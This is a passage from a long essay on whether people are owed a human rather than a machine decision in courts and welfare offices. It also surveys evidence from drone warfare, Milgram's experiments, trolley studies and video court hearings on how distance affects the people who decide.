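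The objection sounds stronger when more is at stake. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, considers a defendant who gets a life sentence and a patient who can't get cover for a treatment that would save his life. She argues that both deserve a human decision, even if human experts would have decided exactly as the machine did.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka's argument relies on recognition respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall described in 1977 as giving someone's standing as a person due weight in deciding how to treat her. Darwall contrasted it with appraisal respect, which is esteem for someone's character or achievements. A judge may have no esteem for a burglar, but she still owes him recognition respect, because everyone is entitled to it simply as a human moral agent. The argument runs as follows:

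1. Some decisions go to the core of a person's life and fall to someone who already has duties to that person, such as her judge or her doctor.
2. Whoever makes such a decision owes her recognition respect.
3. Recognition respect requires a moral agent to endorse the judgement for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for her life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
4. A machine can't bear that weight, and someone who merely reports its output doesn't.
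5. Therefore an institution that leaves such decisions to a machine fails to respect the people concerned, even when the machine is right.

This failure is different from a responsibility gap. Everyone knows who the patient's doctor is, but she has not taken up her duty.

The argument starts from existing relationships, so it applies less clearly to war. Susienka sets autonomous weapons and self-driving cars aside, partly because they often have to act too fast for a person to step in. She doesn't say whether welfare offices are covered. She wants the public to debate which decisions should be reserved for humans, and expects these to include decisions about liberty, health and relationships. There is a good case for including Hallam's, because an official's job gives him duties to her, and someone who loses her income can lose her home.

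The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which has some support from ordinary life. A doctor who checks her phone while telling a patient he has terminal cancer has wronged him, even if the diagnosis is correct. But Susienka seems to ask for more than attention. She writes that a decision which changes someone's life "ought not leave us cold". An experienced judge may read every page of a file, think hard about what prison will do to the defendant, and calmly pass her thousandth sentence. It would be odd to say she has failed to respect him. The premise is more plausible if bearing the weight means understanding what the decision will do to someone and accepting it as one's own, whatever one feels.

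Philosophers dispute whether machines can make moral judgements. Susienka grants that machines can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but thinks they lack the self-awareness and vulnerability that moral agency requires. She adds that even if a machine could bear moral responsibility, we would still have to ask whether doctors or judges should give it duties that come from their own relationship with someone.

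Many institutions keep a person at the end of the process, so it matters what counts as merely reporting a machine's decision. In some Chinese courts, a platform called Phoenix drafts judgments, which a judge reviews and signs. The Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas* cites a report from April 2025 that courts had used it in over 15,000 cases. A judge endorses the judgment if she works through the case and agrees with the draft, but only reports it if she signs because the platform is usually right.

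### The complaint about statistics

Susienka also objects that machines judge people by their postcodes or their parents' conduct. She thinks a defendant deserves a judgement about his own case rather than a report about people who resemble him in a few ways.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines this complaint using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, has good reason to bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence. If the screen was not in fact blue, the owner's mistake needs no special explanation, but the friend's does, perhaps colour blindness. An office that stops Hallam's benefit because nine in ten people with similar payments have steady wages has the owner's kind of evidence, whereas reading her employer's letter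 would give it the friend's kind.

Huq accepts that the difference matters when officials decide what someone did in the past, since penalties deter people only if they depend on how people actually behave. But he points out that a machine can use evidence about the individual and a human can rely on generalities. For example, a caseworker who assumes that people from Hallam's street cheat is relying on bad statistics, while a language model that reads the letter is using evidence about her. So this complaint gives Hallam a reason to insist that her file be read, but not that a human read it.

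### What delegation does to the people who delegate

Susienka also argues that delegating decisions to machines harms the deciders. She takes up the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy depends on "effective responsibility", people's sense that they help to shape the society they live in. If software inferred citizens' wishes from their data and acted on them, she thinks, people would come to see public decisions as nothing to do with them and would become less able to make them. This would damage their own dignity as well as that of the people they decide about.

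Applying a law also gives people a chance to question it. Jurors have sometimes acquitted defendants who plainly broke a law the jurors thought unjust. Susienka argues that people who have to impose a punishment are more likely to ask whether anyone should suffer it. A system that reliably predicted what judges would do under the present law wouldn't give anyone that chance.

This part of the argument is a forecast for which Susienka offers little evidence, and it can't show that Hallam was wronged. A country could keep its officials in practice by having them decide one case in ten and leaving the rest to machines. The officials' judgement might be as good as ever, but nine in ten claimants would get no human decision. Huq similarly points out that human deciders may help legal rules develop, but that this is a reason to employ some of them and doesn't give any particular person a right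 to one.

### Decisions that belong to someone

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that ethical questions are personal in a way that scientific ones are not. He imagines three men who ask for help:

- Adam's father is in a coma. If treatment stops, his organs could save three people, and if it continues he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.
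- Brian uses an app to work out what a mortgage will cost him.
- Charles takes his car to a garage and follows the engineer's advice.

Brian and Charles are being sensible, but Adam seems shallow. According to Sparrow, this is because anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody else can make Adam's decision for him. If it turns out badly, Adam can't console himself that he used the best app, and any remorse will be his.

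Sparrow adds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on who makes it. The same sentence can be profound when spoken by someone who has faced a terrible choice and banal when printed on a tea towel. People stand behind their words because their lives show whether they understand what they are saying. A machine has no such life and can't feel remorse, so Sparrow thinks it can offer moral advice only in the way a book can.

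The argument applies better to Adam than to a judge. Adam is deciding as a son, and his relationship with his father is part of the problem he faces. Defendants can fairly complain if their sentences depend on their judge's life history, and courts try hard to prevent this. Many official decisions also look more like Brian's. Any competent person could work out whether back wages count as regular income. Sparrow's point has more force when an official has discretion, for instance over whether to make a widow repay money that the office sent her by mistake.

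Sparrow's conclusion about responsibility here is hard to reconcile with his earlier *Killer Robots*, where he thought it unfair to blame programmers or officers for the choices of a truly autonomous weapon. He now says that if a machine faces an ethical question its designers and users couldn't anticipate, one or both of them become responsible for whatever it does, which would close the responsibility gap he described in the earlier paper.

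### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, think one of the best reasons for keeping juries is that jurors can imagine themselves on trial. They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. Judgement is then a form of self-rule, and whoever judges has reason to think "there but for the grace of God". A machine will never stand trial, however accurate it is, and they say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

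One possible reply is that we want judges to be exposed to judgement because of its effects. People who might one day be defendants have a motive to keep trials fair and punishments bearable. If designers could make a machine fair and restrained by other means, that motive might be unnecessary. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson anticipate this reply by treating role reversal as a requirement that holds even if machines produce better results. But many human decisions then fail the requirement too. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, and a senior official with a good pension is unlikely to need Hallam's benefit.

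A later article by Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), connects the idea to mercy, which they think a humane legal system needs and nobody could automate, even in principle. Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right, since nobody is entitled to it. He is correct about mercy, but people can have a right to ask for something without having a right to receive it, as prisoners do when they petition for clemency. Hallam might similarly have a right to put her case to someone who can make an exception.

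### A qualified right

Most people with cancer want the most accurate diagnosis available and don't much mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, contrasts this with criminal sentencing, where he thinks something valuable would be lost by using a robot judge, even if its sentences were less biased and more consistent than a human's. A human judge and a defendant are fellow citizens who can make demands of each other. A robot doesn't share in human solidarity and can't be held to account as a human judge can, and its explanation may not give reasons the defendant can understand.

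Tasioulas's contrast with medicine can be reconciled with Susienka's view that doctors have the same duty as judges. A diagnosis is a finding of fact, while whether to go on treating someone is a decision about her life. A hospital could use a machine for the diagnosis and still have a doctor decide whether to continue treatment.

Tasioulas also argues for human decision-making where there is no single best answer. A bail decision, for example, depends on the chance that the accused will run away or offend again, the seriousness of the charge, and the effect of detention on the accused's children. If nobody can rank these considerations on one scale, several decisions may be equally reasonable, and there is value in people choosing between them. But Tasioulas recognises that this conflicts with treating like cases alike. A defendant who gets the harsher of two reasonable sentences may not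 care that the judge's freedom to choose has value.

*AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas 2024) proposes a qualified right to a human decision. It would prohibit machines from making certain decisions and, where machines may decide, let people opt out or appeal. Hallam could choose whether to opt out, but a prohibition would bind her even if she preferred the machine, so it needs a justification beyond what she is owed. Susienka's worry about deciders might provide that justification.

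Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Tasioulas, asks whether the person reviewing a decision might use a more powerful AI to do it. If Hallam's reviewer did so and only passed on the AI's answer, Hallam would have received a second decision made by a machine and signed by a human.

Tasioulas's argument about explanation has weakened the most of the reasons he gives, because language models can now give reasons that a defendant would understand, even if those aren't always the reasons behind the decision. His points about reciprocity and solidarity don't depend on how well a machine can explain its decisions.

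### Huq's doubts

Huq argues against a right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him as an advocate of one. Huq begins with a case that seems to support such a right. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq thinks such stories mislead because they leave out the errors that human review introduces. If everyone rejected by a machine can appeal to a person, some people who were correctly rejected will win. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors. People with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case. In a welfare programme with a fixed budget, each undeserved success takes money from someone who needs it.

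Huq supports this view with evidence from criminal justice. In 2005 the United States Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Two studies of probation officers found that predictions became less accurate when officers overrode a risk assessment tool. Huq therefore wants institutions to test and repair the whole system, and he suggests that people might have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one.

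The probation studies are better evidence than the sentencing figures. Two judges can give different sentences for the same crime without either being mistaken, and Tasioulas would say that some of the variation is reasonable. Racial disparity is harder to defend that way. Repairing the system is also a poor answer to Catherine Taylor, who needs somewhere to live now. Huq replies that an error doesn't by itself wrong anyone, since criminal courts knowingly accept some risk of convicting the innocent. But those courts also hear appeals, and few people would think a trial fair if the verdict couldn't be appealed.

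Susienka assumes that the machine is accurate, so evidence about errors doesn't affect her main claim, but Huq's remarks on dignity do. He points out that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger review your failings and rank you in a few minutes. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and Huq thinks welfare claimants might feel the same. He suspects that the wish for a human is little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary.

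People may get used to machine decisions, as Huq predicts, but people can also get used to disrespect. Many servants once thought it ordinary that their employers never learned their names. Huq's prediction would count against Susienka only if the respect she describes were a matter of convention, like taking off one's hat. Some of it probably is, and a personal signature on a letter may come to mean as little as a wax seal does now. But convention seems less likely to settle whether anyone should have to understand what a life sentence will do to the person serving it.

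Huq also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. In a 2020 discussion of predictive tools, he said machines were unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, which are the ones Susienka and Tasioulas care about most. But his reason was technical, so unlike Susienka's, it weakens as machines improve. Language models already handle many questions that he thought machines could not handle.

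In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) argues that the European version of the right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, a conclusion close to Huq's. He wants the law to protect human agency in other ways, whether or not it also requires a person in the process.

### Bad deciders and good machines

A human decider may be bored, prejudiced or in a hurry. If Hallam's official despises people on benefits, his decision is human but shows her no respect. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the inference that machines should decide because people are flawed. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares people and machines only by their errors. But those considerations do not help Hallam if her official is contemptuous. A right to a human decision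 does little for her unless it also requires the official to treat her decently and have enough time to read her file.

Accuracy can also matter more than respect. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases, which found that about 20 per cent of the defendants whom judges released went on to offend again, and that relying on a machine's forecasts could have cut this to 10 per cent. Other researchers doubt that anyone can predict violence by individuals. If the figures are right, a judge who insists on deciding without the forecasts shows respect to defendants at the expense of their partners, who have at least as strong a claim on her. Susienka allows that using a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, and asks only that people recognise what they are giving up. Her argument therefore supports a claim to a human decision, but one that other claims can outweigh. Often an institution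 can meet both claims by having the judge consider the forecast and then decide.

Some people would choose an AI judge. Susienka mentions those whom a country's courts have repeatedly treated with bias, and says she would not stop them. This fits the idea that recognition respect is for the benefit of the person judged, who can waive it as a patient can decline to hear her diagnosis. It fits the second half of her argument less well, because officials lose practice in judging even if claimants are content with the machine.

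### What people find fair

Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* refers to research in which people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference known as the human-AI fairness gap. These ratings can't settle whether people are right or show which of a judge's advantages they have in mind. Someone may call a robot judge unfair because she expects it to make more mistakes, or because she thinks it won't listen, and engineers might be able to fix both. To test whether people share Susienka's view, an experimenter would have to tell them that the human and the machine are equally accurate, hear the same evidence and give the same reasons, and then see whether a gap remains.

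Survey results are mixed. In a 2018 poll by the consultancy Accenture, most American patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. This is better evidence about attitudes to physical presence than about attitudes to machines, since a virtual appointment may well be with a human doctor. In a 2021 poll, over half of Europeans said they would support replacing some of their national legislators with AI. Susienka takes this as a sign of how little people now trust one another and their institutions. That may be right, but the result also suggests that many of them don't regard a human decision-maker as essential.

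The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people are more willing to obey officials who they think have heard them out and treated them fairly, although a 2017 review questioned how strong the evidence is. These findings give an office a practical reason to let Hallam speak before it decides, but they don't show that the listener has to be human.

Deferring to people's preference for human decisions can also lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which found far fewer of them. The decisions were about pipes, which are not owed recognition respect, so the residents gained nothing of the kind that Susienka describes. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions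 by AI.

### Which kinds of presence respect requires

The arguments for a human decision ask for different things, and none of them strictly requires the decider to be in the same room.

| Ground for a human decision | Bodily with the person | Perceives her through a medium | Attends at the time of decision | Makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing the moral weight | No | Helpful | Yes | Yes |
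| The personal character of ethics | No | Helpful | Yes | Yes |
| Role reversal | No | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| Reciprocity and solidarity | No | No | Yes | Yes, at first or on appeal |

Susienka's argument requires a person who understands the individual case and makes the judgement her own. Susienka sometimes writes as if this person must also see the one being judged, for example when she speaks of bearing witness, and Sparrow thinks that faces and voices help us tell whether someone means what he says. But a judge can do what the argument requires without meeting the defendant, if she spends a morning with the papers, pictures what prison would mean for his family and writes out her reasons. An official who sits across the desk from Hallam and reads a result off a screen does not do this, and neither does the committee that agreed the income limit for claimants in general.

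Respect of this kind takes time. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool draft rulings on contested unemployment claims for a human referee to check and sign. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Five minutes may be enough for a referee to read the main documents in a simple case and reach her own view, but in a complicated case she could hardly do more than read the draft.

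Meeting the claimant might still help. A judge who works only from papers can take responsibility for a decision, but she may more easily forget that the papers concern a person.

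## How does distance change the way people decide?

An official who stops Ruth Hallam's benefit after reading her file never sees how she reacts. If that makes the decision easier for him, there is some moral distance between them, meaning that he is less aware of the people his decision affects or feels less for them. Awareness and feeling don't always go together. A bomber crew may know roughly how many people a raid will kill and feel nothing, and cinema audiences cry over characters they know are fictional.

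Many institutions still have people make decisions, but through a screen. Most of the evidence about how this affects them comes from war, psychology laboratories and the courts.

### Killing at close range

Dave Grossman, a former American army officer who taught psychology, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that soldiers find it harder to kill the closer they are to the victim. Bomber crews rarely see exactly what they have done, while a soldier with a bayonet does, and someone who kills with his bare hands has to overcome the most resistance. He can tell whether his opponent is young or old, scared or angry, and can't deny to himself that he is attacking a person. Grossman thinks the face matters so much that soldiers find it easier to kill from behind, even at close range.

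Some of his evidence is weak. He relied on the military writer S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 to 20 per cent of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. The historian Roger Spiller later found no sign that Marshall had collected such figures.

Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *Not so remote drone warfare*, objects that many of the worst atrocities of recent decades happened at close range. Killers in Rwanda used machetes. At Haditha in Iraq in 2005, American marines shot 24 unarmed civilians at close range, including children as young as one. These cases show that closeness often fails to stop people from killing, but it could still make a difference. Grossman accepts that orders, group pressure and an aggressive temperament also affect whether people kill, and any of these might overcome the resistance he describes. Testing his claim would require comparing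 similar people under the same orders at different distances.

### What a screen hides and what it shows

When the crew of the *Enola Gay* bombed Hiroshima, they saw a blinding light and a cloud, and felt the shockwave. They didn't see anyone burn. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, uses their case to argue that remote fighting weakens the knowledge that Aristotle required for responsibility. His argument has four steps:

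1. To exercise moral responsibility, a person must be able to put herself in the place of those her act affects.
2. She can do this only if she knows them as vulnerable people like herself.
3. Someone who fights through a screen can't see their faces or bodies properly.
4. Therefore she can't exercise full responsibility for what she does to them.

Coeckelbergh, who draws on Levinas's account of the face, adds that a screen can blur a pilot's view of a man and also present him to her as a target from the start. Analysts, lawyers and politicians may have put him on a list before she sees him.

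Coeckelbergh then revises the argument, because drone crews spend most of their time watching. Their cameras can pick out faces, and a crew may follow one person for weeks. Colonel Scott Brenton, who flew Reaper drones from the United States, described seeing parents with their children and kids playing soccer. Another operator watched women weep as people carried bodies out of a house he had hit. Crews also make up stories about the people they follow, and begin to notice that these people have families and jobs, as they do. Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging". He compares it to hacking, since a camera meant to help people kill can make them reluctant to do so.

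He concedes that it doesn't generally stop them, and that he relies on press interviews. Drone operators know that the public suspects them of treating war as a video game, so they have a reason to tell journalists how much they feel.

The first version of his argument also fails to distinguish knowing a fact from having a vivid sense of what it means. The *Enola Gay*'s crew knew that they were dropping a bomb on a city. They lacked a vivid sense of what it would do to people, but Aristotle doesn't count that as ignorance of the circumstances. A drone crew that mistakes a wedding for a gathering of fighters, however, is ignorant of an important fact, and it may have an excuse if it looked as carefully as it could.

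### Are drone crews remote?

Jeangène Vilmer thinks physical distance is the wrong measure of how remote drone warfare is. He distinguishes this from perceptual distance, which depends on what someone can see and hear, and from epistemic distance, which depends on what they know about the other person. An infantryman who looks his enemy in the eye usually knows nothing else about him. A drone operator thousands of kilometres away may know when her target gets up, whom he visits and how he plays with his dog.

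Fighter pilots are often more distant in this sense than drone crews. One French pilot of a Mirage jet said that people on the ground were only little black dots to him, and that he would never see the dead. He drops his bomb on a target someone else has chosen, then flies home. A drone crew may find and follow the target, fire, and then stay to count the bodies.

In 2020 Jeangène Vilmer interviewed French drone crews. France based them at an airfield in Niger, near the fighting, while many American crews work from the United States. Each French cockpit held a pilot, a sensor operator, an intelligence officer and an image analyst, who in the American system may be in three different places. The French wing's commander said that sitting together encouraged them to correct one another, so that if one started to treat the mission as a game, another would point out that there were women and children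 on the screen. A captain who had moved from jets to drones said that he had felt no closer to his targets in a jet, and that responsibility now weighed on him more heavily.

These interviews are good evidence that some operators feel close to what they do. But Jeangène Vilmer quotes only four members of one wing, including its commander, and all four are describing the ethics of their own work. Their accounts also can't show that they decide differently from crews who feel less. And a crew that watches a man for weeks may feel they know him well when what they believe about him is false.

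One French image operator said that when the pictures are too hard to look at, the crew zooms out to protect itself. This is understandable after a strike. But if a crew zoomed out before a strike and missed a child walking into the frame, it could hardly use not seeing her as an excuse, because it had chosen to see less.

People disliked distant weapons long before drones. In 1139 a church council banned bows and crossbows against Christians, and in 1936 the novelist Georges Bernanos imagined an engineer in slippers who destroys a city and worries only about missing his dinner. But many of the old complaints were about cowardice, because an archer could kill a knight without facing him. Those complaints concern the fairness of killing without risk, which is a separate question from whether a distant killer notices what he is doing.

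### How much distress do crews suffer?

Wayne Chappelle and colleagues published a survey of 1,084 American drone operators in 2014. They found that 4.3 per cent reported symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 per cent in studies of troops returning from deployment. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used medical records from 2003 to 2011 to compare 709 American drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had about 25 new mental health diagnoses or counselling cases per thousand each year, and the other pilots had about 16. When Otto and Webber adjusted for age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier problems, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

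Jeangène Vilmer takes such findings as a sign that crews are not emotionally cut off from the people they kill. The rates fit that view but don't prove it, because night shifts, long hours and the daily switch between war and family life are also stressful. Pilots may also hide symptoms for fear that a doctor will ground them.

Distress can also come too late to affect the decision. One American crew member zoomed in on a man his crew had killed, the first dead person he had ever seen. Four days later he started thinking about the man's child growing up without a father, and about two weeks after the strike he broke down and sought help.

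### Shocks at four distances

Stanley Milgram's experiments came close to testing Grossman's claim. In the early 1960s he recruited men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he said was a study of memory. An experimenter ordered each man to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram varied how close the learner was to the volunteer, with 40 men in each version.

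| Where the learner was | Men who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | 26 (65%) |
| In another room, with his protests audible | 25 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 (40%) |
| In the same room, and the volunteer had to force his hand onto a metal plate | 12 (30%) |

Hearing the learner complain made almost no difference to whether the men continued, but far fewer continued when he was in the room. Nearly a third still continued when they had to hold his hand down.

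Milgram also varied how close the experimenter was. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the men obeyed to the end, and some gave weaker shocks than they reported. Distance weakened the influence of the person giving orders as well as that of the person suffering. An official who sits near her manager and far from her claimants is therefore more likely to obey an order that harms them.

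The groups were small and included only men. Some volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, and such doubts may have come more easily when the learner was out of sight, in which case part of the difference came from disbelief rather than weaker feeling. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry reanalysed 21 of Milgram's conditions in 2014, covering 740 people, and found that closeness to the learner was one of eight factors that affected obedience. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it isn't a replication because they reused Milgram's data. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70 per cent of his volunteers were ready to go on. He always kept the learner in another room, so he did not test the effect of distance.

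### Distance or force?

Harming someone up close often means using physical force on him, as it did for Milgram's last group. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues tried to separate the effects of closeness and force. They asked different people about different versions of a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone drops a man from a footbridge into its path. In his book *Moral Tribes*, Greene later reported the share who approved.

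| How the man falls | Is the agent near him? | Does the agent push? | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| The agent pushes him with a pole | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| The agent, standing on the bridge, opens a trapdoor with a switch | Yes | No | 59% |
| The agent opens the trapdoor from far away | No | No | 63% |

Moving the agent away from the bridge made little difference, but it mattered whether the agent used personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles moved the victim. In a second experiment, personal force mattered only when the agent used the victim to stop the trolley, not when the death was a side effect.

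In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues published a replication of the work with about 27,500 people in 45 countries. They found the effect of personal force in every region, but the evidence that this effect depends on the agent's intention was inconclusive outside Western countries.

These experiments measure what people think of an imaginary act, and people may behave very differently when the act is real. Milgram's third group used no force on the learner and still obeyed much less often than the men who couldn't see him. If Greene's result does carry over to real decisions, putting officials in the same room as claimants may do little to restrain them, because stopping a benefit takes only a few keystrokes in either case.

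Abraham Rutchick and colleagues measured behaviour, though only towards insects. They showed more than 330 students a machine that supposedly ground up ladybirds for dye but actually harmed none (CSUN Today, *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance*, 2017). Each student controlled a conveyor belt that carried the insects to the grinder, and had to kill at least two, with no upper limit. Some students were in the room with the machine. Others operated it over Skype, believing it was elsewhere in California or across the country in Virginia.

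The students on Skype killed more ladybirds than those in the room with the machine. Those who thought the machine was in Virginia behaved much like those who thought it was in California, which suggests that the effect came from being out of the room rather than from the number of miles. Students who killed more also reported fewer bad feelings, but killing may have dulled their feelings, or less squeamish students may have been more willing to kill. Killing ladybirds is also very different from killing people. Waytz and Gray, in *Does Online Technology Make Us More or Less Sociable?*, reviewed research on how online technology affects empathy and other social abilities, and judged much of it inconclusive.

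### Bail by television

Courts offer better evidence about ordinary officials, because they have moved thousands of real hearings to video. On 1 June 1999, Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, began holding most of its bail hearings for serious crimes by closed-circuit television. The judge stayed in the courtroom while the defendant faced a camera in the basement. *Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) examined 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007 to see how bail amounts changed.

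The study used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the results after a change depart from it. Average bail rose immediately by about $21,000, or 51 per cent, after adjusting for inflation. For the six crimes examined separately, the rise was between 54 and 90 per cent. The rise also lasted, as bail had been falling by about 0.7 per cent a month before the change and hardly fell afterwards.

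Homicide and serious sexual assault cases still had live hearings, so they serve as a comparison. Bail in these cases rose by 13 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They made up less than 3 per cent of the total, and the margin of error is wide, roughly from a fall of 5 per cent to a rise of 31 per cent. But even the top of that range is well below 51 per cent. This design is much stronger than simply comparing people who appeared by video with people who didn't, since those two groups might have differed from the start.

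The study shows that the new procedure raised bail, but not that distance was the reason, because other features of the hearings could have contributed. The picture was black and white, and dark-skinned defendants were especially hard to see. A defendant who watched the judge on his monitor was looking away from the camera, so he seemed to be avoiding the judge's eye. Hearings took about thirty seconds on average, and the defence lawyers, who were in the courtroom, had often never met their clients and read out a few facts that an investigator had collected at the holding cell.

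So some of the increase may have come from how judges reacted to seeing defendants on a screen, and some from information the judges didn't get. Diamond and colleagues describe an experiment that supports each explanation. In one, mock jurors rated child witnesses as more honest and intelligent when they testified in person than when they testified over closed-circuit television. In the other, researchers provided lawyers to randomly chosen defendants appearing by video, and those defendants were more likely to have their bail reduced.

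The UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Impact of Remote Bail Proceedings on Bail Decisions* notes that the Cook County study covered only bail amounts in felony cases. Judges can also release people on a written promise or into someone's custody, and video might affect those decisions differently.

### The person on the other side of the screen

Video hearings in immigration courts seem to have affected the people being judged more than the judges. *Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (Eagly, 2015) covers 153,835 deportation cases of detained people from 2011 and 2012, about a quarter of them heard by video. A judge in these courts first decides whether the government has grounds to deport someone. If it does, the person will be deported unless she applies for permission to stay (called relief) or to leave voluntarily.

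Only 7 per cent of people who appeared by video applied for relief, compared with 10 per cent of those who appeared in person, and 15 per cent had a lawyer, compared with 18 per cent. Eagly then looked at eight courts that made heavy use of both video and in-person hearings, adjusting for the judge, nationality, type of charge and other differences. In those courts, people who appeared in person were 90 per cent more likely to apply for relief, 35 per cent more likely to find a lawyer, and less likely to be deported. But when people did apply, judges granted relief at about the same rate by video as in person.

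Eagly draws on interviews and court visits to suggest several reasons why people gave up. They thought video hearings were unfair, struggled to present evidence over a screen, had worse contact with lawyers and judges, and had no family or other members of the public in the room. A representative of the immigration judges' association said that people saw the judge as "a big, disembodied head on the television" and sometimes didn't realize that they were in court.

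This was an observational study. Whether someone got a video hearing usually depended on the detention centre's location and the court's equipment rather than the strength of their case, which makes the comparison fairer. But detention centres differ in other ways, such as how many lawyers work nearby.

Equal grant rates alone also don't show that judges were equally strict by video and in person, because video may have changed which people applied. Suppose video mostly discouraged people with weak claims. Those who still applied by video would then have had stronger claims on average than those who applied in person, and judges should have granted more of them. Equal rates would therefore mean that judges were harsher by video. If video discouraged strong and weak claimants alike, equal rates would mean that judges were equally strict in both settings.

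Distance could harm Ruth Hallam more through its effect on her than through its effect on the official who interviews her by video. The official may be willing to read her employer's letter, but if Hallam finds the call confusing or thinks it is a formality, she may never mention the letter.

### Courts that moved online in 2020

*Judging at a Distance* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2026) covers every traffic case from 2020, when the pandemic moved far more hearings to video, in three courthouses in Pulaski County, Arkansas. It finds that courts dismissed charges less often when the hearing was by video. A difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in one group's results with the change in another's over the same period, showed that this disadvantage shrank when everyone used the same technology. Putting everyone at the same distance should not have helped if distance alone made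 judges harsher, so the result suggests that judges form a worse impression of someone on a bad connection than of someone on a good one.

In California, by contrast, outcomes were mostly more lenient where remote hearings were allowed. PPIC, a public policy institute in the state, compared counties that allowed remote criminal hearings in 2020 with those that didn't, and with the same counties at other times. It found that where remote hearings were allowed, fewer arrests led to a conviction within six months, and courts sent fewer convicted people to prison for felonies. After a misdemeanour conviction, white, Black and Latino defendants were each about 2 percentage points less likely to go to jail.

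The Californian findings do not establish that judges were more lenient in remote hearings. The institute knew which counties had a policy of remote hearings, but not which defendants appeared remotely, and some courts adopted the policy but hardly used it. Fewer than 3 per cent of criminal cases went to trial. Plea bargains settled the rest, so prosecutors and defence lawyers may have mattered more than judges. Any case that lasted more than six months also counted as one without a conviction.

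Distance may also hide things a judge should ignore, such as a defendant's race. The Californian results only partly support this idea. Gaps between white and Black defendants, and between white and Latino defendants, narrowed for convictions and jail sentences but widened for fines and probation.

JD Supra's *The Distributed Courtroom* describes an experiment in which actors performed a mock criminal trial in four versions. The versions varied whether people took part by video and whether the accused sat beside a lawyer or alone in a dock. The researchers concluded that video did not compromise the presumption of innocence or make the trial seem less real to jurors. Selection bias is not a problem because the researchers controlled what the jurors saw, but no one's freedom depended on the verdict. The equipment was presumably better than Cook County's, and the jurors could look at the accused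 for a whole trial rather than half a minute.

Litigants disagree about remote hearings. NCSC's *Litigant Empowerment Through Choice* cites one study in which people without lawyers preferred remote hearings, in courts that had redesigned their procedures for remote users. In another study it cites, rural people overwhelmingly wanted to appear in person, perhaps because their judges gave them a lot of help. Someone who would lose a day's wages by attending in person may reasonably choose a remote hearing, even if it makes a worse impression on the judge.

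### Feeling less and being responsible

Distance most clearly affects what people know when they decide. A remote decider may miss a nervous glance, a letter or a child at the edge of the frame. This can excuse her, but only if she couldn't have found out with reasonable effort. A judge who has seen someone's face for thirty seconds on a flickering screen knows she has seen little, so she has reason to find out more.

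Weaker feeling is not an excuse in the same way. Someone who empties a stranger's bank account from his bedroom probably feels less than if he took the money from her purse while she watched. He still knows that the money is hers and that she will miss it, and he could leave it alone. Neither Aristotle's conditions nor Fischer and Ravizza's test requires him to feel anything in particular. People often blame a wrongdoer more when they learn that he felt nothing.

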